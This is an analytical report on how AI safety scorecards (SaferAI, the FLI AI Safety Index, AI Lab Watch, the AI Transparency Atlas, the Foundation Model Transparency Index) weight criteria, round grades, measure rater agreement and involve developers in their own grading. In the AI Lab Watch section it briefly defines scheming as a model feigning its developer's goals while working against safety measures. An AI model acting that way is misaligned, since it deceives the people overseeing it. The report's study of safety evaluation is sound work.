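SaferAI publishes its weights, but they come in layers, and a reader has to multiply them to find out what a criterion is worth. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets out an earlier version of SaferAI's criteria for one dimension. One line asks whether the outsiders who look for unknown risks have the right expertise. It is worth 33% of the part on third parties, which is 30% of the part on unknown risks, which is 20% of risk identification, which is 25% of the total:

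$$0.33 \times 0.30 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 \approx 0.5\%$$

Another criterion on the same sheet, whether the company justifies leaving out certain risks, is worth 5% of the total, or ten times as much.

The weights that Stelling and colleagues used for their twelve frameworks produce an odder result. Justifying excluded risks is again worth 5%, while a policy of halting development when the company can't put sufficient controls in place is worth 3.25%. SaferAI's researchers probably chose sensible weights within each layer and didn't intend the ranking that resulted from multiplying them. Printing every criterion's share of the total in one column would make such results easy to spot.

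A criterion's influence on the ranking also depends on how much companies' scores on it differ. SaferAI gives risk governance 25% of the total weight, and risk analysis and evaluation another 25%. Companies' governance scores range from 7% to 49%, a gap worth 10.5 points in the overall score. Their scores for risk analysis and evaluation range from 5% to 28%, a gap worth less than 6 points. The part on unknown risks counts for 5% of the total, but no company scored above 10% on it, so it can separate two companies by at most half a point.

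### From letters to an overall grade

The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It converts letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Its key omits the values in the middle of the scale, but on the standard scale a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and a D+ is 1.3.

Anthropic's six domain grades in the Summer 2026 edition were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Averaging them gives a lower score than the 2.66 that the institute published:

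$$\frac{2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3}{6} = 2.55$$

The likely reason is that the institute rounds down when it converts a score to a letter but uses the unrounded score in the overall average. A domain score of 2.65 would appear as a C+ but add 2.65 to the average's total. The same calculation for all nine companies gives a result below the published score every time, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for the Chinese developer Z.ai. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some results should have been above the published scores.

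The overall letter grades also fit this explanation. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- than to a C+, but the institute gave it a C+. xAI's 0.65 was 0.05 short of a D-, and the institute gave it an F.

Rounding down also explains why OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C. Its score went from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The scorecard shows this drop of 0.03 as a lower grade with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. If three reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI's score would be based on 18 grades, and lowering two of them by one step each would be enough to cause a drop like this. The decimal scores are therefore better than the letter grades for following a company over time.

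The largest step on the scale is at the bottom. A D- is 0.3 points below a D, but an F is 0.7 points below a D-, so lowering a reviewer's grade from a D- to an F reduces a company's average more than any other single step. The Future of Life Institute also has a simpler key on its website, which uses only whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. If scores were rounded down on that key, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all get a C, and Z.ai, with 0.88, would get an F.

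### Weights based on importance

As of July 13, AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies in seven categories, and Stein-Perlman gave different categories different weights. The table below shows the three highest-scoring companies, and its last row shows what they would have scored if every category had counted equally.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
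| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Published total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **26%** | **20%** | **15%** |

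"Scheming" here means a model pretends to share its developer's goals while working against its safety measures. Readers could click a row, column or cell to see the details behind it, including the finer criteria, which had their own weights.

Stein-Perlman based both sets of weights on how important a subject currently is for safety and how much outsiders can learn about it from the available evidence. Considering the evidence makes sense, because a guess shouldn't determine the result. However, a reader can't tell whether planning gets 6% because it matters less than risk assessment or because outsiders can learn less about it. Publishing separate numbers for importance and quality of evidence would make the reason clear.

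He calls the weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses the site's text more than its numbers. The order of the top three does not depend much on the weights. It stays the same when all categories are weighted equally. For Google DeepMind to overtake Anthropic, planning's weight would have to rise to about 39% of the total, with the other weights reduced in proportion.

The AI Transparency Atlas weights much smaller items. Mamirov and colleagues give 25% to safety evaluation, 20% to critical risks, and 15% each to training data and basic model details. The remaining 25% covers intended uses, inputs and outputs, hardware and software, and risk mitigations. They chose these weights to favor disclosures that matter for safety and governance, but some individual rows are hard to reconcile with that aim.

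| Item in the Atlas | Weight |
|---|---|
| Training dataset | 7% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 5% |
| Cyber risk | 5% |
| Model architecture | 4% |
| Deceptive behavior | 4% |
| All risk mitigations | 4% |
| Name of the organization that developed the model | 1% |
| Red-teaming results | 1% |

The Atlas gives a developer the same credit for naming itself as for publishing its red-teaming results. It has no row for whether a model can carry out AI research on its own, which several companies track in their safety frameworks, so that subject effectively has a weight of zero. Readers can easily miss this kind of weighting because an omitted subject doesn't appear in any table.

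It is also unclear how the weights produced the published scores. Mamirov and colleagues don't explain why there are 36 rows of weights but 23 subsections, or say how many points an item earns when the language models label it "mentioned" instead of "detailed". A vague sentence on deception would earn 2 points out of 100 if "mentioned" items get half credit, but only 1 if they get a quarter.

Weights can affect an index's findings as well as its scores. Mamirov and colleagues list the subjects on which the 50 models lost the most points, led by deception (148 points), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these subjects is worth 4 points per model, so the models could lose up to 200 points on each. Red-teaming results are worth only 1 point per model, so the most they could lose there was 50. The list therefore combines how often developers omit something with how much Mamirov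 and colleagues think it matters. Counting how many models lacked each item would separate the two.

### Best-of rules and the peer ceiling

SaferAI makes an exception to the weighted average when a company can reach the same goal in different ways. Containment, which means security that keeps a model's weights from being stolen or leaked, has three criteria. The first is how precisely the company defines its measures, the second is whether it shows that they are sufficient, and the third is strong verification by an outside party. If the third score is higher than the average of the first two, SaferAI uses it instead of that average. A company that averages 20% on the first two criteria and scores 75% on outside verification gets 75%.

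The drawback of a best-of rule is that some criteria stop affecting the score. The company in this example could delete the description of its containment measures without losing a point, though readers would lose useful information.

Stelling and colleagues calculate a peer ceiling by taking the highest score any company earned on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights. The ceiling addresses the objection that SaferAI's standards are too strict for a young industry, because at least one company has already made each commitment counted in the ceiling.

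The published ceiling of 51% is the average of 47% for risk identification, 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, 54% for risk treatment and 75% for risk governance. The 28% appears to be too low. It matches the highest score that a single company, OpenAI, earned for the whole dimension, whereas the ceiling should combine the best parts of different companies' frameworks. In the study's appendix, the ceilings for the two halves of this dimension are 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 48% for putting it into practice. With their weights of 35% and 65%, these give about 39%:

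$$0.35 \times 23 + 0.65 \times 48 \approx 39$$

Using 39% would raise the overall ceiling to about 54%, which slightly strengthens the study's main conclusion that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. It would also weaken a secondary conclusion. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry lacks robust approaches to risk analysis, partly because the ceiling for risk analysis is so low and only 11 points above the median. At 39%, it would still be the lowest ceiling of the four dimensions, but it would be 22 points above the median.

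### When a strength hides a gap

In any average, a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another, which specialists call compensation. Under SaferAI's method, for example, xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall. NVIDIA's four dimension scores were between 11% and 23%. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks and 21% for analyzing them, but only 5% for risk treatment, which covers the measures that would reduce those risks. The overall scores don't show that xAI's framework has so little on what the company would do about a danger it found.

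A grader can limit compensation by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together instead of adding them:

$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{w_i}$$

With four equally weighted criteria, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores. Uneven scores pull it below the arithmetic mean, so xAI would get about 14% and NVIDIA about 15%. A zero on any criterion makes the result zero.

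A stricter alternative is the minimum rule, which takes a report's lowest score as its total. Applied to the Future of Life Institute's index, the rule would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F, all because of their grades for Existential Safety.

The next table applies these rules to A and B. The last column shows how B would score if its developer added a passing mention of biological risk and another of loss of control, each earning 10%.

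| Rule | Report A | Report B | Report B with two passing mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| Average with weights of 45%, 35%, 10% and 10% | 25% | 18% | 26% |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| Minimum | 25% | 0% | 10% |

Under the geometric mean, adding two nearly empty sentences raises B's score from zero to above A's. A rule intended to punish serious gaps can therefore give a large reward for covering them up. The rule also works badly with redactions, because if a grader counts a withheld item as zero for the low end of a range, that one redaction reduces the low end of the whole report's score to zero.

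The first problem is less severe under the minimum rule, but the rule ignores almost everything a developer does well. A's developer could rewrite its cyber section to B's standard and still score 25%. The rule suits a few criteria that are all essential, but it would be a poor choice for 65, since nearly every company would score zero on at least one.

### Required items, caps and profiles

Graders can also keep the weighted average and add a safeguard, such as requiring certain items and calling a report "incomplete" if it lacks any of them. If biological testing were required, B would get no total, but A would still get one unless the requirement also set a minimum level of adequacy. At a minimum of 50%, neither report would get a total, which seems fair given how little information A's sentence on biology contains.

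A cap is less drastic. The grader might decide that no report without biological tests can score above 40%. B would then drop from 45% to 40% and still rank above A. With a cap of 20%, A would rank higher. Setting the cap takes as much judgment as setting the weights, so graders should choose it before they see any scores.

Caps and required items work best for content that every frontier developer should be able to provide. Requiring biological tests would be unfair to a company whose model only generates music, so the grader would need to mark that item as not applicable. Developers with a good reason to redact a required item would also need an exception, or the rule would push them to publish dangerous details.

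Another option is to publish a profile, with a score for each area and no total. A's profile would be 25, 25, 25 and 25, and B's would be 0, 90, 0 and 90. Reed and colleagues did something similar with their grid of ratings for individual tests. Profiles are easy to defend because the grader doesn't have to decide how many points on cyber are worth one point on biology. Readers decide that for themselves, and a government biosecurity official may weigh the two differently from a bank that worries about hacking.

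However, people want to know which company came first. If the grader doesn't publish a total, journalists may calculate one themselves, probably by weighting every column equally. A long profile can also be hard to read. One of AI Lab Watch's designers, commenting as habryka on Stein-Perlman's post, argued that the numbers help readers navigate what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. He suggested looking at where companies differ most or where scores are unusually high or low, which is a good use for numbers and doesn't require a total.

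### Where the weights come from

All of these weights come from the graders' own judgment. SaferAI's researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was. Mamirov and colleagues based their list of items on the EU AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, then chose each item's weight themselves.

The OECD and Joint Research Centre handbook describes more systematic methods. In one, each member of a panel divides a fixed number of points among the criteria, and the average allocation becomes the weights. The weights are still opinions, but they come from more people, and a wide spread in the allocations would show where experts disagree. The handbook also covers statistical methods that derive weights from patterns in the scores. These seem less suitable here because they can show that two criteria tend to rise and fall together, but not whether a missing biological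 test is worse than a missing cyber test.

The handbook recommends testing how far a result depends on choices like these. A grader can recalculate the scores with many plausible sets of weights, or with one criterion removed at a time, and report how often the ranking changes. Mamirov and colleagues write that their weights revealed serious gaps "invisible under unweighted scoring", but they don't publish the unweighted scores, so readers can't check the claim. Stelling and colleagues discuss possible disagreements over scores in their limitations, but not over weights. The Future of Life Institute's account of its method doesn't mention such a test either.

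Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the Summer 2026 index, and OpenAI leads only in Risk Assessment, where both got a C+. Anthropic would stay ahead unless that domain had an extreme weight. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are much closer, at 0.88 and 0.87. Alibaba Cloud has the better grade for governance, so a slightly larger weight on that domain would probably reverse their order.

The order of SaferAI's top two companies also depends on the weights. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. Anthropic owed its lead mostly to governance, while OpenAI did better on identifying and analyzing risks. OpenAI would come first if the weight on governance were cut from 25% to less than about 19% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. SaferAI has good reasons to care about governance, but its method gives no basis for choosing 25% over 18%. Reporting a tie for first place would be more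 accurate.

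## Whether raters agree and grades can be reproduced

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings could also depend on who did the scoring. The criterion on justifying excluded risks is worth 5% of the total, so a grader who gave a company 50% on it instead of 25% would add 1.25 points to its overall score. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable graders might disagree about whether to give 25% or 50% on this criterion.

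Two graders can give different scores because they read different documents or because they judged the same documents differently. A more thorough search can fix only the first problem.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same score. Suppose two raters score the same 100 yes-or-no items. Both award the point on 30 and both withhold it on 50. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater awarding 10 points that the other withholds. Their percentage agreement is 80%.

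Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each rater awards 40% of the points. If both handed out points at random at that rate, they would both award a point 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both refuse it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree on 52% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

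Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The correction matters most for items that nearly every company fails. Suppose both raters refuse the point on 80 of 100 items, and on the other 20, each awards 10 points that the other refuses. They still agree 80% of the time, but each now awards only 10% of the points, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11.

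Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of raters, allows for missing scores and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters.

These measures can also understate how well raters agree. In AgentStripes, which grades how well developers have engineered AI agents, Naik and colleagues had three language models judge whether each agent was runnable. The models gave a rating of 2 in 74 of 80 judgments. Alpha was only 0.50, because a few differences count heavily when ratings vary so little, but none of the ratings was low enough to fail an agent. Graders should therefore publish the percentage and the counts along with any corrected figure.

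### What the graders publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the easiest scorecard to check. For the first edition, Stanford CRFM had two researchers score every indicator independently and record a source and justification for each score. The two then discussed their disagreements until they settled on a score. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes the same procedure, and Wan and colleagues also used two scorers in 2025.

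| Edition | Pairs of company and indicator | Initial disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

The 2023 figure corresponds to a kappa of 0.67. The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100. If both scorers awarded about 41% of the points, chance agreement would be about 52% and kappa about 0.78. This estimate is rough because the average comes from the final scores, not the initial ones.

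In 2025, the scorers initially disagreed on about 11 of each company's 100 indicators. If each final decision had been as random as a coin toss, most of the differences would have canceled out, leaving a typical error of about 1.6 points. But if one scorer had been more lenient on all 11, the two scorers' totals for that company would have been 11 points apart. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases. The index could help distinguish them by publishing how often each scorer awarded the disputed point.

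These rates also leave out errors caused by missing evidence. In 2023 and 2024, the researchers scored evidence that had already been collected. If a document was missing, both scorers would withhold the point, and that would count as agreement.

At SaferAI, one researcher scores each criterion and two others review the score. Outsiders can dispute the published reasons, but they can't calculate an agreement rate, because the procedure produces one agreed score instead of several independent ones. The reviewers may also be reluctant to move far from a score they have already seen. If the same person scores a criterion for all twelve companies, a strict scorer lowers every company's score, which distorts the ranking less than being strict with only some of them.

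Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, so there was no second rater to compare him with.

The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from seven reviewers who all chose a C or from a panel split between A's and F's.

### How precise is a panel's average?

Suppose seven reviewers grade one of the institute's domains, and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points. (This number is invented, since the real spread is unknown.) The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if the institute recruited a different panel of seven similar experts:

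$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.26$$

That standard error is almost as large as the 0.3 points between a B and a B-. For a domain average of 2.3 (a C+), a range of two standard errors either way would be about 1.8 to 2.8, or from just above a C- to just above a B-. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and with only three reviewers the standard error would rise to 0.40.

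The overall grade averages six domains, so it should be more precise than the grade for a single domain. If a reviewer's strictness in one domain were unrelated to their strictness in another, seven reviewers per domain would give an overall standard error of about 0.11. But someone who grades harshly on governance probably grades harshly on risk assessment too. If the same seven people graded every domain, and each was equally strict in all six, the error would stay at the single-domain value of 0.26.

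OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions. Even the smaller error is more than three times that size, so a change in panel members could explain the drop.

Comparisons within one edition are more reliable, because a harsh reviewer who grades two companies lowers both scores. Anthropic scored 0.38 more than OpenAI in Summer 2026, but that gap is uncertain if reviewers disagreed about which company was better, and readers would need the individual grades to find out. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming reviewers, although with only three of them, readers might be able to guess who gave each grade.

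### Raters who see different evidence

AgentStripes gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from the evidence. For each AI agent, software compiles an evidence file of up to 90,000 characters of code and documentation, and a panel of three language models rates the agent from that file. Naik and colleagues compared two panels' ratings of eight agents, with both panels using the same evidence file for each agent. They also compared two panels' ratings of 22 agents, most of whose evidence files had changed between the ratings.

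| | New panel, same evidence | New panel, mostly new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that differed | 13.2% | 25.1% |
| Both panels gave a rating, but not the same one | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Only one panel could give a rating | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Agents with the same overall level | 8 of 8 | 11 of 22 |

Most of the extra disagreement came from items that one panel could not rate. When both panels rated an item, they usually agreed, and alpha for those items was 0.81 even when the evidence had changed. But the overall levels matched for only half the agents, with a kappa of 0.09. Alpha was high because it excludes items that only one panel rated, while missing ratings were factored into the overall level.

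A grader of safety reports could make the same mistake by calculating agreement only for the items that both raters found. If one rater finds a report's section on biological tests and the other doesn't, that should count as a disagreement, since the first will probably award credit and the second will give a zero.

The comparison is weak because Naik and colleagues did not choose the eight agents at random, all the judges came from one family of models, and there were no human raters. They also ran a more direct test on nine agents. Having the software give priority to files whose names suggested safety controls changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, while only 6 of 54 changed between two panels that worked from the same file.

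In all 22 cases where the main panel could not rate one of the capabilities that decide an agent's level, judges pointed to material that existed but was not in their file. In three of those cases, the material was in the project's README, its introductory document, but the software had cut the README off at 6,000 characters. Similarly, a language model given only the opening sections of OpenAI's Astra card would miss the cyber tests, which are in section 10.

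### Raters who judge the same evidence differently

Giving raters the same evidence removes only part of their disagreement. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors score 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects. Both assessors used the same frozen version of the code, list of permitted files and scale from 0 to 3.

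The two raters gave identical scores on 18 of the 30 items, or 60%, and were within one level of each other on 29. The ordinary kappa was 0.41. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how it penalized larger gaps. All three kappas come from the same 30 pairs of scores, so a grader who publishes one should specify which kind it is.

Disagreements like these can cancel out in the total score or add up. The assessors differed on four controls for the project vLLM, but both gave it 12 points out of 45. They differed on eight controls for KServe, and one gave it 16 points while the other gave it 19.

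Huang and colleagues found that the assessors disagreed mostly on controls where the evidence was a written description rather than a dedicated file they could inspect. For example, a project might describe scanning its code for vulnerabilities without an automated check that enforces it. The only gap of more than one level was for KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor graded 0 and the other graded 2.

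This is discouraging for anyone who grades safety reports, which consist largely of written descriptions. When a developer writes that it restricts access to model weights, outsiders have no configuration file to check. A rubric can reduce the problem by stating what a description must contain, such as who has access and how the company enforces the limit. Huang and colleagues had both assessors recheck the evidence and kept the lower score if it was still ambiguous. That rule produces a consistent answer, but it lowers the scores of developers that do good work and describe it badly.

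Expertise and training do not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model answers to invented mental health questions. They used a detailed five-point rubric with eight factors, after a 90-minute session of practicing and comparing scores. The intraclass correlations for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, all usually considered poor. Pooling the factors gave 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers.

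Raters agreed least on how clearly the model acknowledged its limits (alpha = −0.203). One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only if the model explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy.

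Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was systematic and reflected different but defensible views of good care. Averaging a 4 and a 2 produces a 3, a score that neither expert would have given. Disagreement was greater for answers about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage, than for answers about ADHD.

A more specific rubric would probably have helped with the factor on limits. Raters could easily agree, for instance, on whether an answer contains the words "I am an AI." But the rubric's author would then have to settle the dispute over whether those words are necessary. Adding reviewers reduces the standard error but doesn't settle the dispute either, because the average still depends on how many strict and lenient reviewers the organizer invited.

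### Language models as raters

Language models can score far more documents than people can. For the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues took a majority vote among three language models, at a total cost of under $3, or less than a tenth of a cent per vote.

Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human raters, so it is unclear how often a person would have chosen the same labels. They also don't report how often the three models agreed or explain what happens when each assigns a different label.

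A majority vote improves accuracy if the models make different mistakes. On a yes-or-no item, three models that are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. If they always made the same errors, every vote would be unanimous, but only 80% would be correct. The Atlas gives all three models the same search results. When the search misses a page, they will probably all choose "absent", and their agreement will make a wrong score look certain.

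*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study by Gurram that compared automated graders with people. The two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. A single language model reached 0.57, and a group of three reached only 0.43.

Caban and three language models from different companies examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. They agreed closely on which agreement statistic each paper reported (alpha of 0.83), but much less on whether that statistic was appropriate for the paper's method (alpha of 0.54), which is a matter of judgment rather than something printed in the paper. These results suggest that language models are better suited to recording whether a safety report contains a test result than to judging whether the test was adequate.

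The models also gave the same answer to the factual question in 95% to 100% of repeated runs. But one model broke a rule in its written instructions in 36 of the 127 cases where the rule applied. Each model had to quote the sentence that supported its answer, and 8% to 10% of the quotes did not appear in the paper.

These problems don't rule out using language models for scoring, since people make mistakes too. A grader could have people score a random sample of items without seeing the models' labels, then publish the agreement for each criterion. At costs as low as the Atlas's, the grader could also repeat the whole search and scoring ten times for under $30 and report which scores changed.

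### How much agreement is enough?

Caban proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the consequences of a score.

| Use of the score | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting | 0.80 |

The first and last values match the guidance of Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha. He treats 0.80 as the standard for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative ones. The 0.70 value has less support. Caban also uses 0.70 as a minimum for the intraclass correlation elsewhere in the proposal, and there calls it a round-number convention set just above Krippendorff's minimum.

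For yes-or-no scores from two raters, kappa and alpha are usually close enough for a rough comparison. The transparency index's kappa of 0.67 in 2023 would fall slightly short of Caban's standard for safety scoring. The estimate of 0.78 for 2025 would meet that standard but not the one for regulatory use. Agreement on Caban's judgments about whether papers used suitable statistics would fail every standard in the table. Caban acknowledges this and bases the paper's argument on the simpler finding that 26 of the 55 papers reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance.

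Graders should apply such an agreement standard to each criterion, because an overall figure can hide low agreement on some criteria. In AgentStripes, alpha for the main panel was 0.85 across all 40 capabilities but below 0.667 for ten of them. It was only 0.22 for whether an agent reports its own failures.

Caban argues that the grader should not lower the minimum agreement when raters can't reach it, since poor agreement is a sign that the thing being scored needs a clearer definition. Until the grader finds one, it could publish the raters' comments on that criterion and leave the criterion out of the total.

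### What makes a grade reproducible

Reproducing a grade can mean repeating the arithmetic or repeating the judgment. Naik and colleagues recalculated the levels of all 30 agents from the stored ratings and got the same results, but a new panel with the same evidence files gave three of the agents a different level. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic if a grader publishes its item scores and weights, but repeating the judgment takes more information.

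The grader should first save a dated copy of every document and record which parts each rater saw. If language models do the rating, the grader should also save their instructions and answers and record exactly which versions were used, since a company can change or retire a model.

Each score should come with a quoted passage and its location, so that a reader can quickly find the basis for it. Software can check that the quotes are real, but someone still has to read a sample to check that they support the scores. Naik and colleagues confirmed that 99% of their main panel's quotes existed in the cited files. They have not yet tested whether the quotes support the ratings.

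The grader should also publish each rater's scores from before any discussion, because averages alone don't show whether raters disagreed about which report is better. Suppose one rater gives Report A 25% for adequacy and another gives it 50%, while both give Report B 45%. Report B ranks first, with an average of 45% against 37.5% for Report A, but the second rater scored Report A higher. If raters want to stay anonymous, the grader could number them instead of naming them.

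A pilot round can catch unclear wording early. Two raters score a few reports, compare their results and rewrite the anchors they interpreted differently. If they disagree about Report A's sentence on biological tests, for example, the grader can add that a bare statement of the finding earns 25%. The raters should then measure their agreement on new reports, because they will naturally agree about Report A after discussing it.

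Finally, the grader should publish the disagreements that remain, along with the criterion and each rater's reasons. Checking agreement needn't double the work, because the second rater can score only a sample. SaferAI, for example, could ask a second researcher to score a random 100 of its 780 items without seeing the first scores. If the two agreed on 80 of them, the agreement rate for all 780 would probably be between about 72% and 88%.

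## Developers' part in their own grading

A developer's staff are most likely to notice when raters miss a document, so some graders ask for their help. Developers can supply evidence, answer questions, dispute draft scores, and publish new material to fill gaps the grader points out.

The main scorecards differ in how much of this they allow.

| Scorecard | Evidence the company prepares | Chance to dispute draft scores | New material |
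|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | A report on all 100 indicators, from seven of 13 companies | Yes, for all 13 | Counts if the company discloses it publicly during the process |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Answers to a survey, from five of nine companies | No such step in the published method | Counts up to June 3, 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | Nothing beyond the published framework | No such step in the published method | SaferAI rescored frameworks that companies updated during the assessment |

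### The 2025 transparency index, from invitation to final score

Developers had some influence on the Foundation Model Transparency Index before anyone scored them. Wan and colleagues limited several indicators to a developer's five largest data sources, partly because of earlier conversations with developers. Outside researchers and the index's advisory board then reviewed the new indicators.

In late April 2025, the team asked 23 companies to take part. Seven agreed to prepare reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. That was 30% of the companies contacted, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. The three highest scorers that year, IBM,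 Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

The seven companies had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request, so that staff could collect information from different teams and get permission to release it. The index's team prepared reports for six other companies that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

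After scoring all 13 reports, the team sent each company its draft, with the evidence, score and reason for every indicator. The companies that hadn't prepared reports got drafts too. Each company had a week to give a first response, and many then exchanged emails or met with the team. Wan and colleagues report that, on average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

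The paper doesn't specify which companies these averages cover, but they probably cover the seven that prepared their own reports. Scores are whole numbers, so changes at 13 companies couldn't produce the second average, 9.71, but a total gain of 68 points across seven companies would. If the averages do cover those seven, the companies updated about 132 disclosures and gained 68 points in total, which raised their average score from about 44 to 54. At least 68 individual scores would have changed, and more if any went down. A few scores changed because the team was making its scoring more consistent, not because of the companies' replies.

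Letting companies reply to their draft scores tends to push the scores up, because companies have little reason to question points they didn't deserve. Suppose a grader wrongly withholds six points from a company and wrongly awards it six others. The draft total is correct, but the company disputes only the six points it lost. If the grader restores them, the final score is six points too high. To offset this, a grader could have someone outside the company challenge a sample of the awarded points.

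A company that doesn't reply to its draft may lose points for information it has already published. The index team's main mistake was missing information. When the team compared its own searches with those of an AI agent, the agent had found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company. The agent caught some of the team's omissions, but others may remain.

At the end of the process, the team sent each company its final report to check and sent the release materials a few days before publication.

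### Why participants score higher

The seven companies that prepared their own reports scored 54 on average, and the other six scored 25. Preparing a report may not account for the whole gap, because companies chose whether to take part, and a company that is already open has more to report and risks less by taking part.

Wan and colleagues checked for this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only through something already public, such as a change log, terms of use or openly released model weights. Writing a report shouldn't much affect scores on these indicators, but the companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 of the six points, compared with 3.5 for the others. This suggests that the companies that wrote reports were already more open.

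That probably explains only part of the gap. The companies without their own reports earned about three quarters as many points as the others on these six indicators, but less than half as many on the whole index. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from information only the companies could supply. On 59% of the indicators about training data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, only companies that had prepared their own reports earned a point. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its use after release.

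With so few companies, a single one can also distort the comparison. IBM scored 95, while the other six companies that prepared reports averaged 47. Anthropic responded to its draft but didn't prepare a report, and its score of 46 was higher than those of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own.

A grader could measure the effect of participation more directly by first scoring every company on public evidence alone, then inviting them all to respond. The change in each company's scores would show how much its participation added. The grader could also record whether each change came from the company pointing to an existing document, persuading the grader to read the criterion differently, or publishing something new, which is the only one of the three that gives the public new information.

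### What grading has drawn out

The 2024 edition of the index is the clearest evidence that grading can get companies to disclose more. The team first required company reports that year, and 14 companies sent one, covering the same 100 indicators as in 2023. Wan and colleagues report that these companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company assessed in both years published something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half of their points from new information.

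This is stronger evidence than the 2025 gap between participants and other companies, because it concerns information that the same companies hadn't previously made public. But the willing companies may have been the easiest to persuade, so the result doesn't show how much a reluctant company would disclose. Some of the willing companies might also have published the information anyway, although the two editions came out only seven months apart.

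The new disclosures also varied in how much they revealed. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models, which outsiders can otherwise only estimate. Companies that reported using no human labor for training data could do so in one sentence.

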